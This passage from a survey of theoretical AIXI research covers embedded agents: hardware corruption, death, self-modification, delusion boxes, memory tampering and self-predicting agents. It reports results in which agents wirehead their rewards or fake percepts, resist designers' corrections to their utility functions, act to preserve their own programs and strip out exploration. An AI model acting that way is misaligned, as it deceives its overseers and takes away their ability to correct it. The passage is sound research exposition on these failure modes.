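4. Choose the action that AIXI would take after this history.

The agent must always break ties between equally good actions in the same way, or it couldn't reconstruct its own choices. Recalculating those choices multiplies the running time by roughly the number of steps so far. It doesn't make the agent harder to approximate in principle, since a program can still approach nearly optimal behaviour in the limit.

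Suppose the cleaning robot can earn 0.5 per step in a safe corridor. In the irradiated room, careful work earns 1 and smashing things earns 0, but the radiation turns four out of five attempts at careful work into smashing. The robot has made five attempts in the room.

| | Usual version | Recomputing version |
|---|---|---|
| Actions in its history | 1 × careful work, 4 × smashing | 5 × careful work |
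| What it learns | Careful work earns 1, smashing earns 0 | Careful work earns 1 about one time in five |
| Expected reward in the room | 1 | About 0.2 |
| What it does next | Returns to the room | Goes to the corridor |

The usual version keeps expecting 1 and receiving 0.2. On-policy value convergence, the theorem that AIXI's estimate of its own value becomes accurate, doesn't rule this out, because it applies only to histories that AIXI's own policy has produced.

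Before Wyeth's proposal, an anonymous AIXI specialist had defended the ordinary agent against a similar objection. The specialist argued that if someone tampers with the chip so that one action has the effect of another, the result is another computable environment, which AIXI can learn like any other. That is correct if the history contains the actions AIXI meant to take. But if a flipped bit corrupts the decision itself, the intended action may never have existed anywhere in the machine, and the agent can recover it only by recomputing it.

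### The theorem and its assumptions

Wyeth proved a precise version of this idea. Let μ be the true environment, and let f be a rule for the corruption, which gives the probability of each actual action when the agent attempts a particular one after a particular history. Let μ_f be the environment that receives the attempted action, corrupts it according to f and then responds as μ would to the result. Then

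V(recomputing agent corrupted by f, μ) = V(AIXI, μ_f)

The recomputing agent earns as much reward under corruption as AIXI would earn in μ_f, an environment that contains the corruption from the beginning. This is because the recomputing agent always attempts the action that AIXI would take in μ_f after the same percepts. The corruption and the environment then respond in the same way, so each sequence of percepts has the same probability in both cases.

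If μ and f are both computable, μ_f belongs to AIXI's class, and AIXI's usual guarantees apply. Wyeth takes this to mean that the agent deals with corruption optimally, though only in the limited sense in which AIXI is optimal.

The theorem doesn't mention anvils. An agent that has never experienced any corruption has no particular reason to expect that an anvil will cause it. Wyeth's argument that the recomputing agent would avoid the anvil needs several further assumptions:

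- The hardware runs a very good approximation of AIXI.
- The agent can observe what it actually does, for example by seeing its own arm move, so that it notices when this differs from what it intended.
- Before the agent controls anything powerful, engineers let it learn about the physical world and interfere with its hardware in small, harmless ways.
- The interference follows the same physical laws as everything else, so a hypothesis that includes it needs only a short addition to the agent's model of the world.

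The agent could then infer that if a small current in one part of the machine disrupts its actions for a second, crushing the machine would probably disrupt them permanently, and the reward might stay at 0 forever. It would avoid the anvil for this reason, without ever believing that the machine produces its choices. It would treat the machine only as something that can interfere with how its choices affect the world.

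The last step rests on AIXI's preference for simple hypotheses, not on a proof. The step is plausible for an agent that has learned a lot of physics, but a hypothesis in which small currents cause corruption and anvils don't would fit the same experiments.

Wyeth thinks an agent with so much evidence about its hardware is unlikely to conclude that its choices don't control its movements, even though physics determines those movements whether or not anyone interferes. As long as the machine works properly, the agent's recalculated choices match its observed movements exactly. Predicting the same movements from the physics of the machine would be extremely difficult, and AIXI's hypotheses can't contain AIXI's own computation. The hypothesis that its choices control its movements therefore gains weight whenever it is true.

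A real machine would only approximate AIXI's choices. If it later gained computing power, it might mistake its earlier, poorer decisions for corrupted ones. The agent also seems able to learn about its dependence on hardware only from interference that affects its performance, not from seeing computers. Wyeth has since studied an agent that predicts its own actions and handles much of this corruption without recalculating anything.

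### How AIXI treats its own end

A falling anvil may also stop the percepts altogether. AIXI can represent this, because its hypotheses are semimeasures, whose probabilities may add up to less than 1. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proposed to read the shortfall as the probability of death. If the agent has history h and takes action a in environment ν, this probability is

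L(h, a) = 1 − Σ(e) ν(e | h, a)

where the sum covers all possible percepts e. Death here means that no further percept arrives. The agent can't act again either, because a policy chooses each action in response to the latest percept.

Martin and colleagues proved that this kind of death has the same value as entering a state that the agent can never leave and in which every reward is 0. The values are equal because neither missing futures nor futures with zero reward add anything to the expected reward. An agent can therefore take death into account even if its designers never told it what death is.

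It also means that whether the agent prefers survival depends on the range of the rewards. Suppose an agent knows its environment, where one action gives a reward of 0.5 forever and the other ends the percepts at once.

| Rewards | Value of living | Value of dying | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 0 | Live |
| The same rewards minus 1 | −0.5 | 0 | Die |

Subtracting the same number from every reward normally doesn't change an agent's choices, but here it reverses them because the value of death stays at 0 while all other values fall. Martin and colleagues proved in general that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if rewards are never negative and some other action has a positive value. If rewards are always negative, the agent takes any action that brings certain death.

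They tentatively suggested a use for the second case. An agent with negative rewards would want to destroy itself, and might do so as soon as it became capable enough, before it could improve itself enough to endanger people. They admitted that a suicidal agent is also a safety risk, and that giving it a relatively harmless way to end itself would be a serious design problem.

AIXI doesn't know its environment, so it has to estimate the risk of death, and it can never learn about that risk by dying. Suppose it compares two worlds that are identical except that the first kills it with probability 0.1 at every step and the second never does. Each step it survives counts in favour of the safe world. After 50 steps, the odds have shifted towards the safe world by a factor of about 194, even if the dangerous world is the true one and the agent had only a 0.5 per cent chance of getting this far.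 Martin and colleagues proved that in computable environments, AIXI's estimate of the risk at its next step approaches zero as it survives, whatever the real risk is.

This applies only to risks that AIXI takes. An AIXI that always chooses a safe action over jumping off a cliff gets no evidence about the fall and may go on believing that it would be fatal. Similarly, an AIXI that starts out believing anvils are fatal can keep that belief forever, but one that has survived many smaller knocks will have grown more confident that knocks are harmless. Pain signals and observable corruption are valuable because they give the agent evidence about damage while it can still act on that evidence.

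### Other readings of the missing probability

Solomonoff's mixture contains semimeasures only because no algorithm can weed out the programs that stop producing output. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter point out that this leaves the meaning of the missing probability open, and they compare three readings:

- **Death:** the sequence of percepts may really end.
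- **A defect in the predictor:** some hypotheses have merely stopped making predictions. One can ignore these hypotheses at each step and scale up the rest until the probabilities add up to 1, a procedure called Solomonoff normalisation.
- **Ignorance:** the percepts continue, but the agent has no idea how. It considers every way of distributing the missing probability among the possible futures, and a cautious agent judges each policy by the worst of them.

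The cautious calculation uses the Choquet integral, a generalised average for probabilities that don't add up to 1. If 0 is the lowest possible reward, the worst future is one in which every reward is 0, so the result is the same as under the death reading. In other cases the two readings can lead to opposite choices.

Wyeth and Hutter give an example of a "perilous" environment with two actions. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time it has a 1/2 probability of producing no percept and ending the interaction. The discount weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The agent can take either action 1 forever or action 2 forever.

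| Reading | Value of action 1 | Value of action 2 | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1 | 2/3 | Action 1 |
| Ignorance, judged by the worst case | 1 | 4/3 | Action 2 |
| Normalisation | 1 | 2 | Action 2 |

The second row differs from the first because no reward in this environment is below 1. Even in the worst case, a cautious agent expects a reward of 1 per step, instead of nothing, after its predictions run out.

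The ignorance reading also removes the link between negative rewards and suicide. If all rewards lie between −1 and 0, the worst future gives a reward of −1 forever, so the agent avoids losing probability just as it would with rewards between 0 and 1. But Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst, and suggest someone might still find a philosophical argument for a particular normalisation.

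They also generalise AIXI so that it can pursue goals other than the sum of its rewards. Its designers can then assign a utility to every history, including those that end, and so decide how bad an ending is. The utility has to be continuous, which roughly means that events in the distant future can make only a small difference. Otherwise there may be no best policy, as when an agent can collect a single prize that grows slightly with every step it waits.

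Assigning a utility to death would help with the anvil problem only if the agent also gave death a realistic probability. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match the real chance of dying. The missing probability comes from programs that have stopped producing output, and a program can stop doing so while the agent's computer is working perfectly.

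## What would an AIXI-like agent do if it could rewrite itself?

Radiation or a falling anvil can change an agent's program by accident, but a capable agent might also change its own program on purpose, to think faster, to pursue a different goal or to convince others that it will keep a promise. We can't use AIXI's definition to predict when an agent would do this. AIXI evaluates each action by assuming that the same maximisation will choose every later one, so the formula can't represent an action that changes how the agent chooses afterwards.

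### A promise AIXI can't make

A game with two robots shows how this can make an agent lose reward. Rob carries cargo worth $1. Omega carries cargo worth $100 and will swap only if it can be sure that Rob will hand over his cargo. Omega can't simulate Rob's whole program, so it looks at the first eight registers of Rob's computer. It makes the trade only if they contain a particular short program that drops Rob's cargo at the next step and does nothing else.

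A simple program written for this game gets the $100 every time. Suppose instead that Rob runs AIXItl, the computable substitute for AIXI. AIXItl writes its chosen action to a single output register and has no control over the registers that hold its own program. Omega therefore never finds what it is looking for, and Rob never gets the $100, no matter how many times it plays and even if it can read Omega's program.

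Defenders of AIXI have replied that the problem is how the engineers connected AIXItl to the robot. A human would lose too, since people can't overwrite their brains with a fixed list of commands. The engineers could instead connect AIXItl's output to the registers that hold its program. But after the first rewrite, the robot might no longer be running AIXItl, in which case the theorems about AIXItl wouldn't apply to it. The robot would also start without knowing which programs work, so it would probably replace its program with a useless one.

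One proposal avoids this problem by giving the robot a backup. AIXItl writes a program, the robot runs it until it finishes, and then the backup restores AIXItl, which observes the result and writes the next program. For AIXItl, writing a program is an action like any other. This robot could make Omega's promise if Omega tolerated the backup. But AIXItl wouldn't know that its own decisions depended on the backup, so it would have no particular reason to protect it.

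A more general defence is that AIXI's hypotheses include worlds where its actions stop having any effect after a certain step and another program takes control of the robot. AIXI could then plan a rewrite as if appointing a successor. The successor would have to be computable, so it couldn't be AIXI itself. AIXI would also have to consider the right hypothesis likely before its first rewrite, when it had never seen what a rewrite does, and it might not get to make another if the first went badly.

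### Why AIXI gains nothing from thinking faster

AIXI would gain nothing from rewriting itself to become more intelligent, although people usually expect an intelligent machine to do this. Its definition gives it unlimited computation between one percept and the next, so a faster AIXI would take the same actions at the same steps and receive the same reward. If making the rewrite reduced its reward at all, AIXI would do better to stay as it is.

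A real agent may have to give up reward now to improve its program. Suppose it earns 0.5 per step, but could spend ten steps without reward improving its program and then earn 0.8 per step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the improvement has a value of 0.9^10 × 0.8, or about 0.28, compared with 0.5 for the current program, so the agent should leave its program alone. With a factor of 0.99, the value is about 0.72 and the improvement is worthwhile. This comparison requires knowing how much reward the extra computing power will bring. AIXI's definition provides no way to work this out, because it assumes that computation uses no time or resources.

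Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a design for an agent that decides when to improve itself. It can rewrite any part of its own program, but only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. In a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau called it a very nice design but said that Schmidhuber had not specified it fully enough for anyone to tell whether it works, and that finding proofs takes an extreme amount of computation. An ordinary search through programs only has to run each candidate, whereas the Gödel machine also has to search for a proof about each one. Orseau estimated very roughly that this raises the computation required from exponential to doubly exponential.

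### The Simpleton Gambit

A separate line of work ignores how much computation an agent needs and asks what the agent would do to itself if it could. *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011) gives agents modelled on AIXI the ability to modify their own code. The environment can read the code but not change it, though it can still influence the agent by rewarding some programs more than others.

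In what Orseau and Ring call the Simpleton Gambit, the environment offers the agent a very high reward for making itself stupid. According to LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit*, an agent that accepts can take no further actions except some default one. A utility-maximising agent accepts anyway, because by assumption no other choice would bring it as much utility.

Suppose the agent earns 0.5 per step and is offered 0.9 per step forever. If it is certain the offer is genuine, it accepts. If it thinks the offer might be false, and that a simpleton would then receive nothing, it accepts only if the probability of a genuine offer is above 5/9, or about 56 per cent. An agent that accepts a false offer can no longer change its mind.

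The same reasoning applies to agents that want something other than reward, as long as the environment can offer them enough of it. An agent that wants only to preserve its original program is an exception, because accepting any offer would destroy the one thing it values.

### The delusion box

An agent may also find it easier to change what it sees than to change the world. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, by Ring and Orseau, describes an agent that can do this with a "delusion box", a device between the world and the agent's senses. Each action has two parts, one that affects the world and one that programs the box. The box can pass on the world's percepts unchanged or replace them with whatever the agent chooses.

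Ring and Orseau compared four agents, which plan much as AIXI does but have different goals.

| Agent | What it wants | How it treats the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | Reward | Sets its own reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that show it has reached its goal, as soon as possible | Fakes those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | To predict its next observation correctly | Replaces the world with a simple pattern |
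| Knowledge-seeking | To rule out as many environments as possible | Doesn't use it consistently |

The agent doesn't have to be certain that the box exists. Let P be the probability it gives to the box, and r the average reward it expects if there is a box but it doesn't use it. In the case least favourable to the box, programming a box that doesn't exist brings no reward, while ignoring it brings the maximum of 1. Using the box is then worth P, and ignoring it is worth P × r + (1 − P). The reinforcement-learning agent will therefore use the box at the latest when

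P > 1/(2 − r)

If r is 0.5, this threshold is 2/3.

The goal-seeking agent can prefer the box at a much lower P, because in Ring and Orseau's version each step of delay halves the value of reaching the goal. If reaching the goal in the world takes 20 steps, but faking it takes only three observations, the agent prefers the box whenever P exceeds 2^(−17), or 1 in 131,072.

The knowledge-seeking agent gains little from the box because it already knows what it has programmed the box to show. Orseau told MIRI that knowledge might be the only non-trivial goal an agent can't fake in this way. The 2011 version could still mistake noise for information, but Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter were then finishing a version that avoids this.

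Ring and Orseau argue for these claims but do not always prove them fully, and they assume that the agent has already explored enough to consider the box likely. AIXI might stop exploring before it discovers the box. If it does discover it, nothing in AIXI's definition makes it prefer a genuine reward to one it has given itself.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment change the agent's program as well as read it. In their main example, the reinforcement-learning agent has a delusion box, and its program can only be changed to a simpleton that always sets the reward to 0. If the agent knows its environment, it receives a reward of 1 at every step for as long as its program stays intact. It therefore behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive, and it pays attention to the world only to avoid anything that might alter its program.

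The knowledge-seeking agent also tries to survive, since it would learn nothing as a simpleton, but survival alone doesn't achieve its goal. Ring and Orseau concluded that an agent of this kind may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. But people usually want a machine to do something besides learn. Hibbard's *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* proposes a design that keeps rewards. Its agents learn models of how they calculate future values, and the design uses these models to prevent the agents from corrupting the source of their rewards.

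### Three ways to value a rewrite

Changing one's goals is different from faking one's percepts. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies agents that can replace their policy or their utility function. The utility function assigns each history a number between 0 and 1, which for AIXI is the latest reward.

In one example, an agent plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface, and its utility is the reward it receives for legal moves and wins. Because of a bug in the interface, typing a certain command changes the agent's utility function to one that always returns 1.

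Whether the agent types the command depends on two details of how it calculates value. It can judge the future by the utility function it has now or by the one it will have after the change. It can also assume that its present policy will choose the later actions, or recognise that the changed agent will choose them. Everitt and colleagues define three value functions:

- **Hedonistic:** Q = E[uₜ₊₁ + γ · V(π)]
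- **Ignorant:** Q = E[uₜ + γ · V(π)]
- **Realistic:** Q = E[uₜ + γ · V(πₜ₊₁)]

Q is the value of an action, E is the average over the possible percepts and γ is the discount factor. The present utility function is uₜ, and the action replaces it with uₜ₊₁. V is the value of the steps that follow, calculated in the same way. The agent is evaluating the policy π, but the policy πₜ₊₁ will choose the next action.

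Suppose that γ is 0.9 and good chess earns an average reward of 0.6 per step. An agent whose utility is always 1 has no reason to prefer one move to another, and its careless play earns only 0.1. The agent can make a good move and change its utility function in the same step, so the change affects only its later moves. Scaled to lie between 0 and 1 as before, the values are:

| Value function | Keep the utility function | Change it to "always 1" | What the agent does |
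|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.6 | 1 | Changes it |
| Ignorant | 0.6 | 0.6 | Either |
| Realistic | 0.6 | 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.15 | Keeps it |

The hedonistic agent looks forward to being satisfied with everything. The ignorant agent judges the future by the reward it wants now, but expects to keep playing good chess whatever it does to itself. Only the realistic agent sees that it would play worse after the change. If either of the other two agents makes the change, its designers get the 0.15 in the last row instead of 0.6.

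AIXI belongs with the ignorant agents, because it takes for granted that it will keep maximising.

Everitt and colleagues proved that these results hold in general. Switching to a utility function that always returns 1 is always optimal for a hedonistic agent. A rewrite doesn't change the value an ignorant agent calculates, so the agent may make a harmful one by chance. A realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy only adopts policies whose actions are just as good, judged by its original utility function.

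The proof for the realistic agent goes one step at a time. Suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and is considering a new policy that would act worse after some percept. Every percept has a positive probability in this model, so adopting the new policy has lower expected utility than keeping the old one, and the agent keeps the old one. The same argument applies at the next step. Bill Hibbard had shown in 2012 only that some optimal policy never modifies itself, and ignorant agents also have such a policy.

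Everitt and colleagues concluded that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent foresees what a change will do and judges the result by its present utility function. An agent that correctly predicts its later behaviour but judges it by its later utility function will still rewrite its utility function to always return 1.

### How far does the theorem reach?

The theorem shows that the realistic agent makes no harmful change to itself, even though it can make any change at any time. But the theorem assumes that the agent knows exactly what each change will do. Everitt and colleagues point out that a Mars rover also modifies itself when it runs into a rock and damages its computer. A rover would have to learn which actions have such effects, and the theorem doesn't cover how it would do so.

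It also covers only changes to the agent, not to its percepts. The realistic chess player won't change its utility function, but it might alter the chess program to give a reward of 1 for every move. Its utility function counts the reward it receives, so it would value this at more than 0.6. This means it would still use a delusion box.

Another assumption is that neither the percepts nor the utility depends on the agent's modifications. Omega's game breaks this assumption, since Rob gets the $100 only if its registers contain the right program. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, argue that an advanced AI might have good reason to change its own goals if others can partly observe them. This could help it cooperate, bargain, make credible promises or threats, and resist blackmail. A realistic agent could therefore judge that changing its goals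 would serve its present ones better.

The result also leaves out the benefits of faster thinking. The agent starts with an optimal policy, so no rewrite can raise its expected utility. A program that computes the same actions in half the time has the same value as the old one. The agent may adopt it, but has no reason to look for it.

Nor is a realistic agent always what its designers want. Everitt and colleagues list three problems:

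- If the designers made a mistake in the utility function, the agent resists their attempts to correct it, because by its present standard the correction makes things worse.
- If the designers want the utility function to improve as the agent learns about human values, the agent may rewrite itself to stop learning.
- If the designers add exploration, the agent may remove it, because exploration usually lowers expected utility.

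The two-lever example illustrates the last problem. When world A had a weight of 0.05, Thompson sampling had a slightly lower expected value than AIXI. A realistic agent that began with Thompson sampling would therefore rewrite itself as AIXI and never try lever α after that.

### When memory is part of the world

An agent's memory is physical, like its program. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring studied agents whose environment can change their memory but not their program.

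The agent's one way to detect a false memory is to work out what it would have done at each step and compare this with the actions in its record. If they differ, someone has tampered with the record. Wyeth's recomputing agent reconstructs its past choices in a similar way, but relies on an accurate record of its percepts.

The environment can get around this check. It can let the history grow by ten steps, delete the last five, change the final observation that remains, and repeat. The agent would have taken every action in the record, so it finds nothing wrong, although it has forgotten half of its history. A trustworthy clock would reveal the missing steps, but the environment could still fool a reinforcement-learning agent infinitely often. In some environments, the agent eventually stops exploring and becomes predictable, so the environment can write a false past that contains the actions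 the agent would have taken. Orseau and Ring argue that the knowledge-seeking agent is too unpredictable to be fooled this way more than a finite number of times, though they admit a gap in the argument.

An unreliable memory can also make random behaviour necessary. Suppose the agent has two actions. As long as it repeats the action it took at step 2, the environment resets its memory to the same state and gives a reward of 0. Whenever it takes the other action, the environment gives a reward of 1. A deterministic agent does the same thing every time it has the same memory, so it receives 0 forever. An agent that chooses between the actions with equal probability receives an average of 1/2. AIXI never needs to act randomly, because in its framework the memory is always accurate and some deterministic policy is always optimal.

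### Space-time embedded intelligence

*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) builds up in three stages to a model that puts the agent's program, memory and computation all inside the environment.

Orseau and Ring began with Stuart Russell's idea of bounded optimality, which defines the optimal program as the best one a given computer can run. The program gets a fixed amount of time at each step, and if it hasn't chosen an action by then, the computer takes a default one. They combined this with a universal prior and let the program choose its own replacement. Because its time is limited, a program can get more reward by making itself more efficient.

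Next, they moved the program and its memory into the environment, which they call space embedding. The agent proposes its next program, but the environment determines which program it actually gets. A device outside the environment still does the computing. The agent can in principle predict that people will upgrade its code, which AIXI can't do. But no reinforcement-learning agent can eventually do as well as every other agent in all environments, because for any program, there is an environment that detects it and gives it a reward of 0 forever, while giving every other program a reward of 1.

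Finally, they removed the outside device. The environment now computes the agent, just as the physical world computes whatever happens inside a laptop. Actions and percepts disappear from the definition, because the environment can read and write the agent's bits directly. What remains is:

π* = arg max(π₁) V(π₁), where π₁ has at most l bits

V(π₁ … πₜ₋₁) = Σ(πₜ) ρ(πₜ | π₁ … πₜ₋₁) · [γₜ · u(π₁ … πₜ) + V(π₁ … πₜ)]

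Here π₁ is the string of bits that the programmers put into the world at the start, and πₜ is what that part of the world contains at step t. The distribution ρ is a model of how the universe develops, u is the utility function and γₜ is the discount weight. Without the limit l, the best starting string might be infinitely long. The limit applies only at the start, and the agent may grow afterwards.

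This formula has a single maximum, over the starting string, whereas AIXI's has one at every future step. ρ's predictions include everything the agent later "decides". The programmers make the only real choice, and Orseau and Ring note that the programmers are part of the universe too.

They illustrate the idea with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. The agent starts as a square of cells containing a particular pattern, its "heart". The utility is 1 at every step at which the heart is intact and 0 otherwise. Moving patterns called gliders may come from outside and destroy the heart. The best starting square is the one whose heart is expected to last longest. If the square is large enough, the best one may have to contain something that observes gliders, learns how they move and gets out of their way, though nothing in it has to represent the goal of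 protecting the heart.

This definition covers every problem in this section, because a program that wastes time, damages itself, accepts a bad offer or relies on a false memory gets a lower value than one that doesn't. It also avoids the difficulty of an agent having to reason about its own reasoning, because the formula compares the programs from outside and selects the best one. That program reasons about itself only as much as is useful.

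But the formula gives little help in finding that program. There are about 2.5 × 10^30 starting strings of at most 100 bits, and evaluating any of them requires a good model of the universe. Orseau and Ring admit that we "greatly lack insight" into ρ. AIXI isn't computable either, but its definition at least separates learning from planning, and researchers have approximated each part.

Wyeth and Hutter accept that the model seems to capture all the problems of embedded agents, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little. An "agent" can be any string of bits, including one that does nothing. Orseau had answered a similar objection in the interview with MIRI, arguing that a framework for the real world has to allow for stones as well as agents, because an AI that can copy itself and spread across many machines has no clear boundary. To those who found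 the framework too difficult, Orseau replied that the difficulty comes from the real world.

The formula is a good description of what programmers are trying to find, but no one has yet used it to prove theorems like those about what AIXI learns or when it stops exploring. More specific results need more assumptions about how the agent works.

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, added one such assumption. Their agent adopts a new version of itself only if it can prove that the new version meets a certain standard. It is hard to choose how much the agent may prove about its successors. If its logic is too powerful, it becomes inconsistent and can approve obviously bad changes, but if its logic is too weak, it can't approve obviously good ones. MIRI's *New paper* (2014), which announced the work, mentions another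 failure, in which the agent puts off an important task forever because each version reasons that a later one will do it.

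## What happens when an agent predicts its own actions?

AIXI's hypotheses take its actions as inputs, so AIXI has no beliefs about what it will do next. The most direct way to change this is to apply Solomonoff's prior to the whole history of actions and percepts as a single string. Each hypothesis is then a program that generates both the agent's actions and the world's responses.

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) calls the resulting agent joint AIXI. Researchers had usually assumed that it would fail, and had developed reflective AIXI partly for this reason, but nobody seems to have analysed joint AIXI in detail. It plans as AIXI does, by taking the best action at every future step, and differs only in its beliefs.

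### How an action becomes evidence

AIXI applies Bayes' rule once at each step, after the percept. Joint AIXI also applies it after the action, so a hypothesis gains weight if it gave the agent's action a higher probability than the mixture did.

In the two-lever example, lever β always gives a reward of 0.5, while lever α gives 1 in world A and 0 in world B. AIXI never tries α if world A has a weight of 0.05. Suppose each hypothesis now also predicts the agent's actions, and the agent pulls α 95 per cent of the time in world A but 5 per cent in world B.

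| Action the agent considers | AIXI's weight for world A | Joint AIXI's weight for world A |
|---|---|---|
| Pull α | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Pull β | 0.05 | 0.003 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, trying α is worth 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.5 = 0.725 to joint AIXI, so it pulls α straight away.

Joint AIXI follows a form of evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what one would expect on learning that one had taken it. Causal decision theory counts only what the action causes, and pulling the lever doesn't cause it to pay. The agent's preference for α could be real evidence that α pays, for instance if the engineers who programmed the agent had already tested the levers. If the link is only an accident of the prior, the preference leads to wishful thinking, though in this example the first payout would correct it.

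### An environment that only echoes

Wyeth and Hutter tested joint AIXI's beliefs on what they call the simplest possible environment, in which the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives that number as its reward. AIXI's mixture gives this environment some positive weight w. By dominance, it gives the correct rewards a combined probability of at least w, however long the history becomes, so it must eventually give each correct reward a probability close to 1.

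Joint AIXI has no such guarantee. A 2011 theorem by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane implies that, for some infinite sequence of actions, the joint mixture's predictions never converge to the pattern. At infinitely many steps, it gives the correct reward a probability below some fixed number less than 1, so the combined probability of all the rewards falls to zero.

This can happen because a hypothesis now also has to predict the actions. One of joint AIXI's hypotheses is that the actions are coin tosses and each reward copies the action. This hypothesis is always right about the rewards, but at every step it loses half its weight relative to a program that predicted the action with certainty. Programs that predict the agent better can therefore outweigh it, even if they predict the world worse.

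Solomonoff normalisation, which scales up the predicted probabilities so that they add up to 1, removes the problem here. Suppose the mixture gives the correct reward a probability of 0.7 and the wrong one 0.001, with the remaining 0.299 on programs that produce no further output. Normalisation raises the probability of the correct reward to 0.7/0.701, or about 0.9986. Wyeth and Hutter proved that the normalised mixture learns to predict every deterministic environment in AIXI's class, whatever actions the agent takes, as long as the percepts continue. So joint AIXI's uncertainty about the echo comes from the missing probability, not from continuing to expect the wrong reward. It is not known whether normalisation also works when the environment involves chance, but Wyeth and Hutter think it unlikely.

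The theorem about failure assumes that an adversary picks a sequence of actions that no program could compute. Joint AIXI picks its own actions, which may never form such a sequence. Wyeth and Hutter did not know whether the agent would learn to behave well in reasonable environments, so the widespread assumption that it fails is still unproven.

### Self-AIXI

Joint AIXI predicts its actions but doesn't use these predictions to plan. Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed an agent that does in their 2023 paper *Self-Predictive Universal AI*. Their agent, Self-AIXI, has two separate sets of beliefs:

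- a mixture ξ over environments, which it updates only on percepts
- a mixture ζ over policies it might be following, which it updates only on actions

Self-AIXI plans a single step ahead. It takes the action with the highest value of

Q(a) = E[(1 − γ) · r + γ · V(ζ, ξ)]

where r is the next reward, γ is the discount factor and V(ζ, ξ) is the value of behaving from then on as ζ predicts. Unlike AIXI's formula, this one has a maximum only over the present action. After that, the agent forecasts its own behaviour as it would forecast the weather.

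Planning one step ahead can gradually turn into planning far ahead. At first, Self-AIXI makes a one-step improvement on whatever ζ predicts. As ζ learns to predict these improvements, making another one-step improvement has the effect of planning two steps ahead, then three, and so on. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* compares this to MuZero, a game-playing system that learns to predict the moves its own search will select.

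Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's behaviour converges to AIXI's under two strong assumptions. One, known as a grain of truth, is that the class of policies includes Self-AIXI's own policy, which itself depends on the class. Their paper gave no example of such a class, but researchers have since constructed one using reflective oracles, which answer questions about programs that use the same oracle.

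The other assumption concerns actions that the agent doesn't take, and Wyeth objects that it "essentially assumes the conclusion".

### Sink or swim

An example that Wyeth credits to a researcher known as Diffractor shows what can go wrong. An agent wants to get from one island to another and can easily swim there, but once in the water, it could also choose to sink and drown. The best plan is to jump in and swim.

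Suppose an agent gets a reward of 0.5 per step for staying on its island, 0 for jumping into the water, 1 per step from then on if it swims, and 0 forever if it sinks, with a discount factor of 0.9. If the agent expects to swim with probability s, jumping is worth 0.9 × s. With s = 0.5, this is 0.45, which is less than 0.5, so the agent stays. It would certainly swim if it were in the water, because swimming is worth 1 and sinking 0. But it never jumps, so its prediction of its own behaviour never improves.

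AIXI has no such doubts about its later choices, so it values jumping at 0.9.

The disputed assumption rules out cases like this. Catt and colleagues' condition, which Wyeth calls "reasonable off-policy", concerns the gap between the best possible value and the value the agent expects from its own future behaviour. In the version in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, the average gap after the least favourable action must be less than 1/γ times the average gap after the agent's usual action, where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.9, the first gap can be at most about 11 per cent larger than the second. For the swimmer, the gaps are as follows.

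| After | Best possible value | Value the agent expects | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Jumping | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The second gap is 25 per cent larger than the first, so the condition fails. In effect, the condition requires the agent to know that it will swim before it has ever jumped. The paper also states that mixtures built from Solomonoff's prior don't satisfy the condition, so Catt and colleagues' proof doesn't cover the universal agent it was meant to explain.

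One remedy is to look further ahead. If the swimmer planned two steps instead of one, it would choose both the jump and the stroke, and correctly value the plan at 0.9. Longer plans might require looking further ahead still, but the same paper proves, without the disputed condition, that an agent whose planning horizon keeps growing eventually plans almost optimally by its own beliefs.

Kim and Lee found another remedy, a version of Self-AIXI that chooses a random action with a small probability τ at every step. They proved that its value eventually comes within a small margin of the best possible, with the margin depending on τ. They still had to assume a grain of truth, but nothing about actions the agent avoids.

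Random actions help because they limit how wrong the agent can be about what follows an action it rarely takes. If its overall forecast of the future has an error of at most β, its forecast after an action of probability p has an error of at most 2β/p. With two actions and τ = 0.001, every action has a probability of at least 0.0005, so an overall error of one in a million means an error of at most 0.004 after any single action. Keeping the same limit after two rare actions in a row would require an overall error 2,000 times smaller. The overall error approaches zero, so the forecasts for every plan of a given length eventually become reliable.

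The swimmer will eventually jump at random. At the next step, it almost always chooses deliberately again, so it swims. There is a 1 in 2,000 chance that it sinks at random instead. Kim and Lee's guarantee, like other forms of asymptotic optimality, would still hold even if the agent drowned.

### Self-reflective AIXI

Wyeth combined Self-AIXI's one-step planning with joint AIXI's single set of beliefs and called the result self-reflective AIXI. Its hypotheses can use a reflective oracle, so they include the process that generates its history. As a result, its forecasts become accurate for the actions it takes.

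With the oracle, it makes surprisingly little difference whether the agent starts with joint beliefs about itself and the world or separate beliefs about each. Wyeth showed that each kind of mixture gives every history at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other gives it. The agent can therefore start with either kind of belief and learn whether it and the world are connected.

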